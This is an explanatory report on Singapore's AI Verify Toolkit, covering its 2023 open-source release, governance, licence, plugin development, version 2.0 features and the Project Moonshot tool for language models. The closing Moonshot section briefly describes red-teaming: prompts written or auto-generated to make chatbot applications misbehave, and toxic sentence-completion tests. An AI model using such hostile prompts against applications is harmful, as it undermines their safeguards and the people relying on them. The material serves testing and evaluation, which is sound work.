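# The AI Verify Toolkit: open-source release, versions, plugins and contributors

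## What is AI Verify, and what was made open source in June 2023?

AI Verify is a Singapore government project for testing artificial intelligence systems. The AI Verify Toolkit is software that tests an AI model and produces a report. The AI Verify Testing Framework is a document that sets out what a company should be able to show about how it builds and oversees its AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the toolkit and framework with the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator.

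IMDA piloted the project in May 2022. On 7 June 2023 it made the code open source and announced the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body, to steer further work. IMDA hoped outside developers would improve the software and extend it with plugins, which are add-on packages of tests and report elements.

The toolkit covers what its makers now call traditional AI, meaning models that predict a category or a number from a table of data or an image. A typical example is a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, rather than a chatbot.

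### From model to report

According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, users start by designing the report, placing elements such as a bar chart of fairness metrics on a canvas. The elements they choose determine which technical tests (calculations on a model and a dataset) they have to run and which process checklists (questions about the company's practices) they have to fill in. Users who don't want to design a report can choose a ready-made template that follows the Testing Framework. They then upload the trained model as a file, add a test dataset and enter the settings for each test. The testing is "black-box", meaning the toolkit feeds data to the model and examines the output without looking at the model's internal workings. All of this happens on the company's own machines, so it doesn't have to send its model or data elsewhere.

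AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), dated the day before the public release, shows what the toolkit produces. The 71-page report covers a made-up company's credit-risk model, a logistic regression that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The toolkit ran three technical tests on the model.

The explainability test uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from cooperative game theory. It estimates how much each input feature changes the model's prediction, averaged over combinations of the other features. In the sample, loan amount mattered most, followed by income, age, gender and race.

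To test robustness, the toolkit alters the test data to try to change the model's answers, then measures accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The accompanying text describes the drop as large and suggests adding noise to the training data. It does not discuss the initial 50%, which is about what a coin toss would score if defaulters and non-defaulters were equally common.

The fairness test compares error rates between groups. The user names a sensitive feature, here gender, and picks metrics with the help of a decision tree. One of the metrics in the sample is the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that turn out to be wrong:

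false discovery rate = false positives / (false positives + true positives)

The toolkit calculates this for each gender and reports the difference, where zero would mean equal treatment on this measure. The difference was 0.04 for one of the two predicted outcomes and 0.01 for the other. The company decides whether 0.04 is acceptable.

The rest of the report comes from the checklist. The fictional company answered 85 process checks: 32 "yes" (meaning documentary evidence exists), 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". A "no" triggers a standard warning about the risk and a recommendation, but does not prevent the report from being produced, even if the company gives no reason for the answer. The company gave no reason for its "no" on the sample's only process check on explainability.

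### The framework behind the software

The 85 checks come from the Testing Framework, which covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. Only fairness, explainability and robustness have technical tests. Assessment of the other eight relies entirely on the checklist, and therefore on what a company reports about itself and the documents it can produce.

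Each checklist item gives a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence for that process. For example, in the current edition of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, one desired outcome under transparency is that the people an AI system affects learn about its purpose, limits and risks. One process for achieving this is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company marks each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

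The Foundation also publishes the Framework as a PDF and a spreadsheet, so a company could work through it without using the toolkit. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* describes the software as an implementation of the Framework, but the two no longer match exactly. The Foundation revised the Framework in May 2025 to cover generative AI, and the checks it now lists online add up to 106, while the toolkit's documentation still refers to 85.

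### The 2022 pilot

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A timeline in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives the launch date as 25 May 2022, but the press release from the Ministry of Communications and Information, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), is dated 26 May. The release described AI Verify as a "minimum viable product", with just enough features for early users to try it and send feedback. Ten participants had already tested it or commented on it: Amazon's AWS, DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered Bank, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI, and the IT firm NCS together with the Land Transport Authority.

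The pilot version of the toolkit was not open source. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains that only organisations that had registered for the programme could get it. Much of it, though, consisted of well-known open-source libraries by other developers: SHAP for explainability, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for robustness, and AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness. IMDA added a guided interface, the checklist and a report that a manager could read.

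The pilot's Framework listed all 11 principles but had no assessment yet for security, data governance or inclusive growth. By June 2023, IMDA had added process checks for all three.

IMDA later reported that over 50 companies had shown interest in the pilot, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS. The June 2023 announcement does not include a figure for how many companies tested a model.

### The release of June 2023

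Teo announced the next step on 7 June 2023 at a conference in Singapore. IMDA's press release, available as PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), stated that the toolkit was now open to the open-source community and that a new Foundation would look after it. The Foundation is a not-for-profit and, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Contact Us*, a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA.

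Seven "premier members" were to set its strategy and the toolkit's development roadmap:

- IMDA itself
- Aicadium, the AI centre of the Singapore state investor Temasek
- Google
- IBM
- Microsoft
- Red Hat
- Salesforce

The general members ranked below them and included Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. Sources disagree on how many there were at launch. The PR Newswire text gives "more than 60", while the copy of the same announcement in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* gives "more than 50". The next day, *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* (Chia, 2023) reported in the Straits Times that the whole Foundation had at least 60 industry players. The higher figure looks more likely, since it appears in the dated release and fits the newspaper's count.

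Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee. Only these representatives, not general members, can vote. They elect the chair, and two thirds of them can amend the charter. The charter also provides for a technical committee, but lets the governing committee decide its composition, its duties and when to create it.

IMDA said it needed outside help to develop AI testing. The press release described AI testing technologies as growing but "still nascent", and spoke of a need to "crowd in" the best expertise from industry and research. An early version of the AI Verify Foundation's FAQ said, "We cannot develop AI testing alone." Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, likewise said that system developers, solution providers and researchers could all use and contribute to AI Verify, and that their expertise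 would lead to new and better testing tools.

IMDA had a second motive that predated the release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it hoped during the pilot to collect the metrics and benchmarks that companies used in practice and contribute them to international standards. It also wanted a local community of AI testers to form around the tool. Both goals depended on wide use, which a registration-only pilot was unlikely to bring.

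### What the licence allows

IMDA released the code under the Apache License 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Anyone may use the code, change it, pass it on and sell products that contain it. Whoever redistributes the code must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The software comes with no warranty.

The law firm Bird & Bird, in a summary current to November 2023, noted that companies could build AI Verify into their own products or into the testing and advisory services they sell. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both kinds of company among the intended users. Under the membership charter, a member solely owns any intellectual property it creates with the code.

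A notice in the sample report reserves the term "AI Verify Reports" for unmodified reports that the toolkit generates in accordance with the Testing Framework. A company that edits the results can't present them under that label, although it is free to modify the software.

Contributors submit code under the same licence the project uses to release it. Each contribution needs a Developer Certificate of Origin sign-off, in which the contributor confirms having the right to submit the work. The charter calls for a process that also binds contributors from outside the membership and their employers, if any. Binding employers matters because they often own what their programmers write. Technical documentation has a separate licence, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which permits reuse with credit.

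These terms make it easy to build on AI Verify and don't require developers to share their improvements. A testing firm can write a better fairness test, keep it private and charge for it. If IMDA wanted outside experts to contribute to the shared code, it had to persuade them.

Since the release, the repository has moved on GitHub from the account IMDA-BTG to aiverify-foundation. IMDA-BTG now lists three repositories, none of them AI Verify. The exact date of the move is unclear. The project's introductory README file at the old address has a 2024 copyright line, and AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* directs users to the new account, so the move probably happened in 2024 or later, before that guide was written.

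### What the first release could not do

The software was still a minimum viable product when it was made open source in June 2023, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), published that month.

According to IMDA's fact sheet, the technical tests covered only common supervised-learning models for classification and regression, on most tabular and image datasets. Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers, such as past loans labelled as repaid or defaulted. Classification predicts a category and regression predicts a number. An older FAQ from the AI Verify Foundation says users could upload only certain models from four software libraries (scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost and LightGBM), and that the model and the test data could each be no larger than 4 gigabytes. The developers later added a way to query a model on a company's own server, which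 allowed the toolkit to test models from other libraries such as PyTorch, though at first only for tabular data.

The toolkit did not cover language models. The primer states that it "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs". The timing was awkward, because ChatGPT had come out about six months earlier and Teo's speech opened with it. On the day of the release, IMDA and Aicadium also published a discussion paper on the risks of generative AI. The fact sheet expressed hope that the open-source community would help extend AI Verify to cover generative AI. The Foundation eventually launched a separate tool for this, Project Moonshot, in May 2024.

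The toolkit's other limit, a deliberate one, is that it has no pass mark. In the repository's README, the AI Verify Foundation warns that the toolkit "does not define AI ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a tested system will be free from risks or biases, or completely safe. The 2022 press release had much the same wording. The pilot version of the Framework offered no thresholds for any metric. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA reasoned that AI technologies, their uses and the methods for testing them were all changing too fast, and that thresholds could follow once more companies had used the tool.

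The toolkit checks a company's own claims about its system, and the company usually runs the checks itself. The primer also allows independent assessment and invites auditors to build the toolkit into their services, but companies are not required to hire an auditor.

In the sample report, a chart shows gender and race as the fourth and fifth most influential features in a fictional lender's model. The advice beside it is about whether to share the list of features with stakeholders, or to group them into broader categories if sharing would expose confidential information. It leaves the company, its regulator and the report's readers to decide whether a lender should use gender or race to predict defaults.

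## How does a plugin work, and how does a developer build one?

A plugin is a zip file that adds parts to the toolkit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Extensibility*, the technical tests and process checks that the Testing Framework requires are also contained in pre-installed plugins. An outside developer therefore uses the same mechanism as the Foundation's own programmers.

### The four components

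A plugin needs at least one component, and there are four kinds:

- An algorithm is Python code that runs a test on a model and a dataset.
- An input block is a form that the user fills in on the portal.
- A widget is a report element, such as a chart, that displays test results or answers from a form.
- A template is a report layout with widgets already in place.

Each widget comes with a list of the algorithms and input blocks it depends on, and the portal uses these lists to work out what a report needs. The sample widget in AI Verify Foundation's *Widget* depends on one algorithm, which calculates fairness metrics, and one input block, the fairness decision tree.

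Input blocks collect information from the user. In the documented design, that information goes to widgets, not to algorithms. An algorithm's settings, such as which data column holds gender, come from a separate form, which the portal builds from a file in the algorithm's folder and shows when the user starts the test.

An input block's developer has to write a function that decides whether the user's answers are valid. If the function returns "false", the portal won't generate the report. The starter code in AI Verify Foundation's *Input Block* accepts a form only once the user has filled in every field. A developer who doesn't want this check can make the function always return "true".

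Templates take the least work to build. The AI Verify Foundation recommends designing the report in the portal and exporting it as a plugin, which requires no programming.

### Folders and metadata

Each kind of component has its own folder. A plugin with one of each would look roughly like this:

```
my_plugin/
  plugin.meta.json
  algorithms/
    my_algorithm/
      my_algorithm.meta.json
      input.schema.json
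      output.schema.json
      (Python files)
  inputs/
    my_inputblock.meta.json
    my_inputblock.mdx
    my_inputblock.summary.mdx
  widgets/
    my_widget.meta.json
    my_widget.mdx
  templates/
    my_template.meta.json
    my_template.data.mdx
```

The `.json` files hold structured text that both people and programs can read. The `.mdx` files mix ordinary text with web page components.

The file `plugin.meta.json` describes the whole plugin. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Plugin*, it must give a name, a version number and a global identifier (GID). The author, a description and a web address are optional. No two plugins should share a GID, so the Foundation suggests generating a random one. However, its tutorial uses `my_plugin`, so two developers who follow it exactly will give their plugins the same GID.

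Every component also has an identifier, the CID, which only has to be unique within its plugin. The two identifiers together let a widget use an algorithm from somebody else's plugin. The widget's developer can specify which version of the algorithm the widget needs. If the developer doesn't, the portal doesn't check the version, so an update to one plugin could break a widget in another.

### Building the example plugin

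In the Foundation's guided example, the developer builds a plugin that reads one column of a dataset and prints the values in a report. The plugin is useless as a test of an AI model, but building it covers nearly every part of the process.

To set up, the developer downloads parts of the AI Verify code and installs Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and a command-line program, `ai-verify-plugin`. The program generates skeleton files for each component, which the developer edits. AI Verify Foundation's *Installing AI Verify Developer Tools* lists the program's commands.

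The first command creates the project folder. AI Verify Foundation's *Creating your First Plugin* shows that the folder then contains a licence, a README, the metadata file and a list of files for version control to ignore.

A second command generates the algorithm. The new folder already contains sample datasets and models to test with, and most of its files need no changes. In AI Verify Foundation's *Creating your First Algorithm Component*, the developer edits three things. The input schema, a file that defines which settings the algorithm accepts, gets one required setting: the name of a column. The Python method `generate()` gets the code for the test itself. Shortened, it does this:

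```
data = self._data_instance.get_data()
column = self._input_arguments["feature_name"]
self._results = {"my_expected_results": list(data[column].values)}
```

The first line gets the dataset, the second gets the user's setting, and the third stores the column's values as the result. A real test would do its calculations between the second and third lines.

The output schema, the last of the three, defines a valid result, which here is a list of at least ten numbers under the name `my_expected_results`. The toolkit checks every result against this schema, so a widget's developer can rely on the format of the data.

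Next the developer tries the algorithm on sample data. The example uses a credit dataset and a logistic regression model, with gender as the column to print. The developer enters the file locations and the column setting in a test script, then runs `ai-verify-plugin testa`. The test passes if no error appears. A pass means that the code runs and that its settings and results fit the two schemas, but not that the numbers are right. A developer building a real test would need to compare its output with cases worked out by hand.

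The widget comes next, and the command that generates it is worth quoting in part, because it is where the developer declares the dependencies:

```
--dep "Algorithm,my_algorithm" --dep "InputBlock,my_inputblock"
```

In AI Verify Foundation's *Creating your First Widget Component*, the command also creates a file of sample data for each dependency. A user normally designs the report before choosing the results to put in it, so without sample data the widget would have nothing to display on the canvas. The tutorial's sample values include 33,280 and 90,000, which look more like incomes than codes for gender, but the preview still works because the values only have to be in the right form.

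The input block in that command takes a first and last name. The tutorial's introduction mentions only an algorithm and a widget, so a beginner may not expect to need a third component. Running `ai-verify-plugin generate-inputblock` creates a skeleton input block.

The developer then writes the widget's content in its `.mdx` file, using `getResults` to fetch an algorithm's output and `getIBData` to fetch the answers from an input block. The example widget prints the person's name, followed by the algorithm's raw output.

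The developer can preview the widget before installing anything by opening the playground, a page that runs on their own computer. After changing the widget's file, they can click "Refresh" to see the new version. The playground also displays input blocks and the data they would save. For algorithms, AI Verify Foundation's *Using the Playground* describes only a preview of the settings form and the schemas, so the developer still has to test the calculation from the command line.

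Finally, `ai-verify-plugin zip` packs the folder into one file, which the developer uploads on the portal's Plugin Manager page. The portal checks the metadata files during installation. AI Verify Foundation's *Deploy Your Plugin* also explains how to produce a report with the new plugin. The developer uploads the sample model and dataset, drags the new widget onto a blank report, runs the test, fills in the name form and opens the result. If the algorithm fails, the portal marks the run "ERROR" and provides the error log.

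The tutorial spells the command-line program both `ai-verify-plugin` and `aiverify-plugin`, and the file it creates as version 1.0.0 becomes version 0.1.0 in the upload instructions. These inconsistencies won't trouble an experienced programmer, but a beginner could need an hour to sort them out.

### What the test engine does

The example algorithm gets its dataset with a single call, `get_data()`, and contains no code for opening files. The test engine, a Python library that all the stock plugins share, opens them.

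The variety of model and data formats complicates this work. A company might have saved its model with any of the five supported libraries, each of which stores models differently. The data might be a comma-separated text file, a saved table from the Python library pandas, or a folder of images. Some models also come as a pipeline, which prepares the data in several steps before the model makes its prediction.

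The engine handles this variety with interfaces. An interface is a fixed set of operations that every object of a certain kind must offer, however it works internally. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Test Engine* lists interfaces for data, models, pipelines, algorithms, converters and serializers (which deal with saved files). When a test starts, the engine finds code that can read the user's files and wraps the contents in the matching interfaces. The algorithm's author writes code that uses these interfaces and doesn't need to know which library produced the model.

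If ten tests each had to load models from five libraries, developers would have to write up to 50 pieces of loading code. With a shared engine, they need only five, and supporting a sixth library takes one more instead of ten.

In the earlier toolkit, this loading code sat in a folder of "core modules". According to AI Verify Foundation's *Understanding the Core Modules*, the engine searched the folder for a module that could handle the user's files. The newer engine is a single package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard public collection of Python software. The basic installation reads common table formats and scikit-learn models. Optional extras add support for TensorFlow, PyTorch, and XGBoost with LightGBM, so a developer who tests only scikit-learn models can avoid very large downloads.

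The engine also limits what a plugin can easily test. AI Verify Foundation's *Understanding the AI Verify Test Engine* still lists support only for tables and images. A researcher with a speech recognition test, for example, would probably have to extend the engine before writing the plugin.

### An invented example: two false positive rates

Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants it predicts will default, and a researcher wants to know whether the model wrongly flags one group more often than another. The test data (all figures here are invented) include 200 people in group A and 150 in group B who repaid their loans. The model flagged 30 of these people in group A and 45 in group B.

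false positive rate = people wrongly flagged / all people who repaid

group A: 30 / 200 = 0.15, or 15%

group B: 45 / 150 = 0.30, or 30%

Among people who repaid, then, the model was twice as likely to flag a member of group B. The algorithm could store this result as:

```
{
  "rates": [
    {"group": "A", "false_positive_rate": 0.15},
    {"group": "B", "false_positive_rate": 0.30}
  ]
}
```

A suitable output schema would require a list called `rates` with at least two entries, each containing a group name and a number from 0 to 1:

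```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["rates"],
  "properties": {
    "rates": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 2,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["group", "false_positive_rate"],
        "properties": {
          "group": {"type": "string"},
          "false_positive_rate": {
            "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1
          }
        }
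      }
    }
  }
}
```

The result above passes the schema check. It would fail if the algorithm returned the text "15%", the number 15, or only one group. But the check doesn't detect mistakes in the statistics. If the researcher divided by all applicants instead of by those who repaid, both rates would be too low but would still pass. A result with the two groups swapped would also pass.

Once the result has passed, the portal can give it to any widget that lists the algorithm as a dependency. If the algorithm's CID is `group_error_rates`, the widget calls `props.getResults("group_error_rates")` and receives the same structure. It can then draw one bar for each entry in `rates`, at 15% and 30%. The widget doesn't recalculate anything, so another developer could replace the bars with a table without changing the test.

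Developers don't need to write this plugin themselves. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists false positive rate parity, which compares false positive rates between groups, among the built-in fairness metrics.

### Which steps still hold in version 2.0?

The guided example dates largely from the earlier toolkit. Its setup instructions install version 0.9.0 of the test engine and rule out version 2 of pandas. The engine reached version 2.0.0 on 17 April 2025, according to *aiverify-test-engine* (2025), a page on piwheels, a site that redistributes Python packages.

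The biggest change is that each stock algorithm is now a Python package in its own right. PyPI lists 13 projects under the AI Verify Foundation's account, and ten of them are individual test algorithms. A data scientist can install one with a single command and run it without the portal. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *Accumulated Local Effect*, the page for a test of how each feature influences a model's predictions, begins with:

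```
pip install aiverify-accumulated-local-effect
```

The user then starts the test from the command line, giving the locations of the model and the data. The package writes its results to an output folder. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the user can zip that folder and upload it to the portal for use in a report. Version 2.0 also lets the user upload the model and run the test inside the portal, as in the guided example.

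The tools for developing an algorithm have also changed. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* uses pytest for testing and Hatch for building the package, which many Python programmers already know. The guided example uses the Foundation's own commands for both tasks.

Version 2.0 keeps much of the older design. AI Verify Foundation's *Plugin Management*, written for 2.0, lists the same four components and still has users upload plugins through the Plugin Manager. The stock packages keep their source code in an `algorithms` folder inside a plugin, as the older folder structure requires. In the Foundation's *Fairness Tests*, users still drag widgets onto a report, then select a test result and a completed decision tree. The last part of the guided example, from uploading the model to opening the report, also closely matches the 2.0 portal, so the Foundation has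 probably updated that part.

The steps for setting up and writing an algorithm are the doubtful ones. Developers using the 2.0 engine should no longer need the 0.9.0 file or the path to the core modules folder, since the engine now comes from PyPI. The documentation doesn't make clear whether `ai-verify-plugin` generates an algorithm in the new package format, or whether the 2.0 portal can run one in the old format. It also suggests that users install third-party plugins with `pip` and upload them through the Plugin Manager, but doesn't explain how to turn an installed package into a zip file for the portal.

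Copying a stock plugin from the 2.0 code and replacing its calculation is probably safer than starting from the tutorial's algorithm generator. The tutorial is still useful for widgets and for understanding how the parts fit together.

### What a plugin author has to know

To write an algorithm, a developer needs to know Python, some pandas or a similar library, and enough JSON to describe the settings and results. Most researchers who design tests for AI models already know Python and such a library, and could learn the JSON in an afternoon.

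Widgets and input blocks call for different skills. The portal loads their `.mdx` files as components for React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. AI Verify Foundation's *MDX Guide* covers how to write these components and how to save what a user types into a form, two tasks that may be new to a statistician. The Foundation offers some help, including a video in its *Resource Library* on building plugins.

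A plugin with a single component is valid, so a researcher who only wants to contribute a new test can write just the algorithm. In version 2.0, colleagues could run the test from the command line and read the results file, but the results would not appear in an AI Verify report until someone wrote a widget for them.

That somebody could be another developer, because a widget can depend on an algorithm in a different plugin. The researcher could also copy the tutorial's widget, which uses a few lines of code to print raw output. The report would then include the invented false positive rates, but a manager would see curly brackets and variable names where the stock fairness plugin shows a chart. Making a chart, with text to explain what a gap of 15 percentage points means, could easily take a researcher new to web development longer than the test.

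## What changed in version 2.0, and how does Project Moonshot fit in?

The AI Verify Toolkit has had two generations. The first began with the open-source release in June 2023, and the second with version 2.0, most likely in April 2025. Project Moonshot, the Foundation's separate tool for language models, came out between those two releases.

### The first generation and the API Connector

The first toolkit consisted of several programs that had to run together. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Build and run from source code*, a user opened three terminal windows to start the test engine, the portal and a gateway. A MongoDB database and a Redis data store also had to be running.

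The most notable addition to this generation was the API Connector, which lets the toolkit send test data to the company's own model server and get predictions back. Models tested this way are not subject to the earlier limits on file size and software library. A single test can require thousands of predictions, so users can limit the number of connections and the rate of requests to help avoid overloading the server.

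The AI Verify Foundation notes in the project's older README that the connector supports only tabular data. A company with an image classifier written in PyTorch could neither upload its model nor connect to it.

The early releases are hard to date. The README has no version number or release date for the connector, but its copyright line is from 2024, so the connector probably dates from that year or shortly before. Version 0.9.0 of the test engine, which the plugin tutorial installs, is also one of these early releases.

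### When did version 2.0 come out?

The second generation is easier to date because its test engine is a public Python package with a record of each release. The dates below come from piwheels, except the date for version 2.2.1, which comes from DepScope, a site that tracks software packages.

| Test engine version | Release date |
|---|---|
| 2.0.0a1 (first alpha, an early test version) | 6 November 2024 |
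| 2.0.0a2 | 3 February 2025 |
| 2.0.0 | 17 April 2025 |
| 2.0.1 | 29 April 2025 |
| 2.1.0 | 28 August 2025 |
| 2.2.0 | between mid-September 2025 and 20 March 2026 |
| 2.2.1 | 20 March 2026 |

The developers withdrew a third alpha. Version 2.2.1 was still the newest at the end of April 2026, about 40 days after its release.

These dates are for the library, but the toolkit also includes the portal, the checklists and the plugins. The AI Verify Foundation's *News* has press releases for Moonshot and the updated Testing Framework, but none for version 2.0. The foundation's FAQ, however, dates the Veritas integration, one of the main new features, to April 2025. The first stable 2.0 engine came out that month, so the whole toolkit probably did too.

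Users with a saved model should check which engine version they have. The AI Verify Foundation's quick start guide for 2.0 lists scikit-learn 1.2.2, TensorFlow 2.12.0 and XGBoost 1.7.5 as supported. According to DepScope, engine 2.2.1 requires scikit-learn 1.5.2 and, for the optional extras, TensorFlow 2.18 or later and XGBoost 2.1.1. A model saved in one version of scikit-learn isn't guaranteed to load in another, so a model prepared with the versions in the guide could cause errors in the newer engine.

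### What version 2.0 added

AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* lists three main changes: Veritas, better support for image models and a new portal.

Veritas is a toolkit for checking fairness and transparency in finance, led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Its tests help a company see how fairness and performance trade off at different thresholds. For example, a lender's model typically estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses the loan if that probability is above a threshold it has chosen.

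Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model is correct for 80% of applicants at a threshold of 20%, and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 15 percentage points. At a threshold of 30%, it is correct for 78% and the gap is 6 points. The bank can then decide whether the smaller gap is worth losing two points of accuracy. A fairness score at a single threshold wouldn't show the bank that it had this choice.

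The Foundation says the integration lets financial institutions meet both a common safety baseline and MAS's testing requirements. The toolkit has Veritas checklists as well as tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Getting Started*, a data scientist can run the Veritas library separately, convert the results to AI Verify's format and upload them for a report, so the model doesn't have to go into the portal.

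For image models, version 2.0 added support for custom PyTorch pipelines, which should close the gap that the API Connector left. However, the documentation is inconsistent, because the quick start guide lists PyTorch among the supported models but says that only scikit-learn pipelines work. A company that needs a PyTorch pipeline should try a small one first.

The developers also built a new image corruption toolbox with albumentations, an open-source library for altering images. It damages test images in various ways and measures how well the model still classifies them. PyPI's *aiverify-foundation* lists four packages, which between them offer 19 effects at different levels of severity:

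- General: Gaussian noise, Poisson noise, and salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots).
- Environment: rain, fog and snow.
- Digital: higher or lower brightness, higher or lower contrast, compression, random tilt and saturation.
- Blur: defocus, Gaussian, glass, horizontal motion, vertical motion and zoom.

A company with a traffic camera system could use the toolbox to measure how quickly the system's accuracy falls as simulated rain gets heavier. Simulated rain only approximates real rain, but it costs much less than collecting and labelling photographs taken in bad weather.

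In the new portal, users can now start with the checklists or the tests instead of having to design the report first, and they can use the same test result in several reports. Compliance staff can export a checklist to Excel, fill it in offline and then import it, so they don't have to wait for the developers to finish testing.

Data scientists can also work separately by running their tests from the command line. AI Verify Foundation's *Docker setup* gives one command to start a portal that accepts uploaded results and another to start a portal that also runs tests. With the first, the model can stay on the machine where the data scientist already uses it, but a reader of the report has to trust that the company uploaded results from the right model.

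The recommended memory for version 2.0 is at least 16 GB, compared with 4 GB for the older source installation. The AI Verify Foundation still mentions the API Connector in its 2.0 setup instructions, so the newer features do not appear to have replaced it.

### The technical tests in version 2.0

The AI Verify Foundation groups the tests in its report templates under three principles:

| Principle | Tests | What they measure |
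|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness for classification; fairness for regression; Veritas assessment | Differences between groups, and trade-offs between fairness and performance |
| Explainability | Accumulated Local Effects; Partial Dependence Plot; SHAP | How features affect predictions |
| Robustness | Robustness Toolbox (tables); Image Corruption Toolbox | Accuracy before and after altering the test data |

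The documentation lists eight fairness metrics based on error rates, but they amount to four distinct measurements when the toolkit reports differences between groups, as it does in the sample report. Within each group, the eight rates form four pairs that each add up to 1. For example, a group's true positive rate is always 1 minus its false negative rate, so if the false negative rate is 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, the true positive rate must be 10 points lower.

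The Robustness Toolbox uses a boundary attack, which starts with an altered input that already gets a different answer from the model, then moves it closer to the original for as long as the answer stays different. This produces a small alteration that still changes the model's answer. The attack needs only the model's answers, so it suits black-box testing.

The other eight principles have only checklists. AI Verify Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist* groups the toolkit's 85 criteria by principle, and 67 of them belong to these eight, including 15 for reproducibility and 14 for security. The remaining 18 cover fairness, robustness and explainability, which also have technical tests.

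The AI Verify Foundation revised the Framework in May 2025, changing the balance between principles. Its current list has 17 checks for safety, up from 9, and 15 for transparency, up from 8, while fairness has fallen from 10 to 6.

### One run from the official guide

The Foundation's *Getting Started* guide takes a new user through a test of a credit model. The user downloads a sample dataset and a logistic regression model, uploads both to the portal and marks the model as a classification model. They then select the two files and the Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) algorithm on the page for running new tests, and click "Run Test".

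ALE estimates how predictions change as one feature changes. The algorithm divides the feature's range into small intervals. For each person in an interval, it gets two predictions from the model, one with the feature at the bottom of the interval and one with it at the top. Everything else about the person stays the same. It averages the differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval upwards:

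```
effect at top of interval k =
  average change in interval 1 + ... + average change in interval k
```

Say moving from an income of $20,000 to $30,000 lowers the predicted risk of default by 4 percentage points on average, and moving from $30,000 to $40,000 lowers it by another 2. (These figures are also invented.) Relative to $20,000, the effect is −4 points at $30,000 and −6 at $40,000. Implementations usually shift the curve so its average is zero, which doesn't change its shape.

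A partial dependence plot is a simpler way to answer the same question. It gives everyone in the dataset the same income and averages the predictions. But this can create unlikely people, such as someone with a very high income whose other details are typical of a very low one. ALE changes each person's income only slightly, so it is usually the better choice when features are closely related.

To make the report, the user drags the ALE widgets onto a blank page and selects the saved test result. They can export the report as a PDF or save the layout as a template. This report contains only the ALE section. For a full report, the user would choose the summary template for classification models, which requires all 11 checklists.

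The quick start guide runs the same test from the command line. With the folder names left out, the command is:

```
python -m aiverify_accumulated_local_effect \
  --data_path sample_bc_credit_data.sav \
  --model_path sample_bc_credit_sklearn_linear.LogisticRegression.sav \
  --ground_truth_path sample_bc_credit_data.sav \
  --ground_truth default \
  --model_type CLASSIFICATION
```

The `ground_truth` setting specifies the column with the true answers, which here show whether each person defaulted. In the guide's version, the line with the model file is missing its final backslash, so users who copy it need to add one.

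### Project Moonshot

Most of the toolkit's tests work on models that output a category or a number. A chatbot outputs free text, and two differently worded answers can both be right, so testing it requires other methods.

The developers created Moonshot's repository on 14 December 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*. *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, dates the open beta to 31 May 2024. The launch announcement, carried by the news agency AAP, listed DataRobot, IBM, Singtel and Temasek among the partners. The Foundation agreed to develop common safety benchmarks with MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks.

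Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming. A benchmark is a set of test questions for a language model, such as the true-or-false question in the Foundation's FAQ on whether nasi lemak, a Malay coconut rice dish, is Indian. According to a primer from the AI Verify Foundation (2024), Moonshot includes questions from two established collections, Stanford's HELM and Google's BIG-bench, and companies can add their own.

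On the package page for version 0.4.10, the AI Verify Foundation explains how to set up a benchmark. The basic unit is a "recipe", which combines a dataset of prompts with a metric for scoring the answers. A "cookbook" is a set of recipes on one theme. In a recipe that tests for toxicity, for example, Moonshot gives the model the beginning of a toxic sentence to complete, and a classifier evaluates the completion. A score of 0 to 19 gets an A, and a score of 80 to 100 gets an E.

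The grades are optional, but they depart from the AI Verify Toolkit, which leaves the company to decide whether a result is good enough. They make results easier for a manager to read, though some grade boundaries are arbitrary, such as the one between a score of 19 (an A) and 20 (a B).

Red-teaming means writing prompts intended to make an application misbehave. Moonshot lets a person send the same prompt to several applications at once and compare the responses. It also has attack modules that generate hostile prompts automatically, since people can write only a limited number by hand.

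Later versions added a guided workflow for IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The AI Verify Foundation describes the workflow in the README for version 0.7.3, but it isn't on the page for version 0.4.10. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reported on the draft kit during a public consultation that ended on 25 June 2025. It said testing tools would follow gradually through Moonshot.

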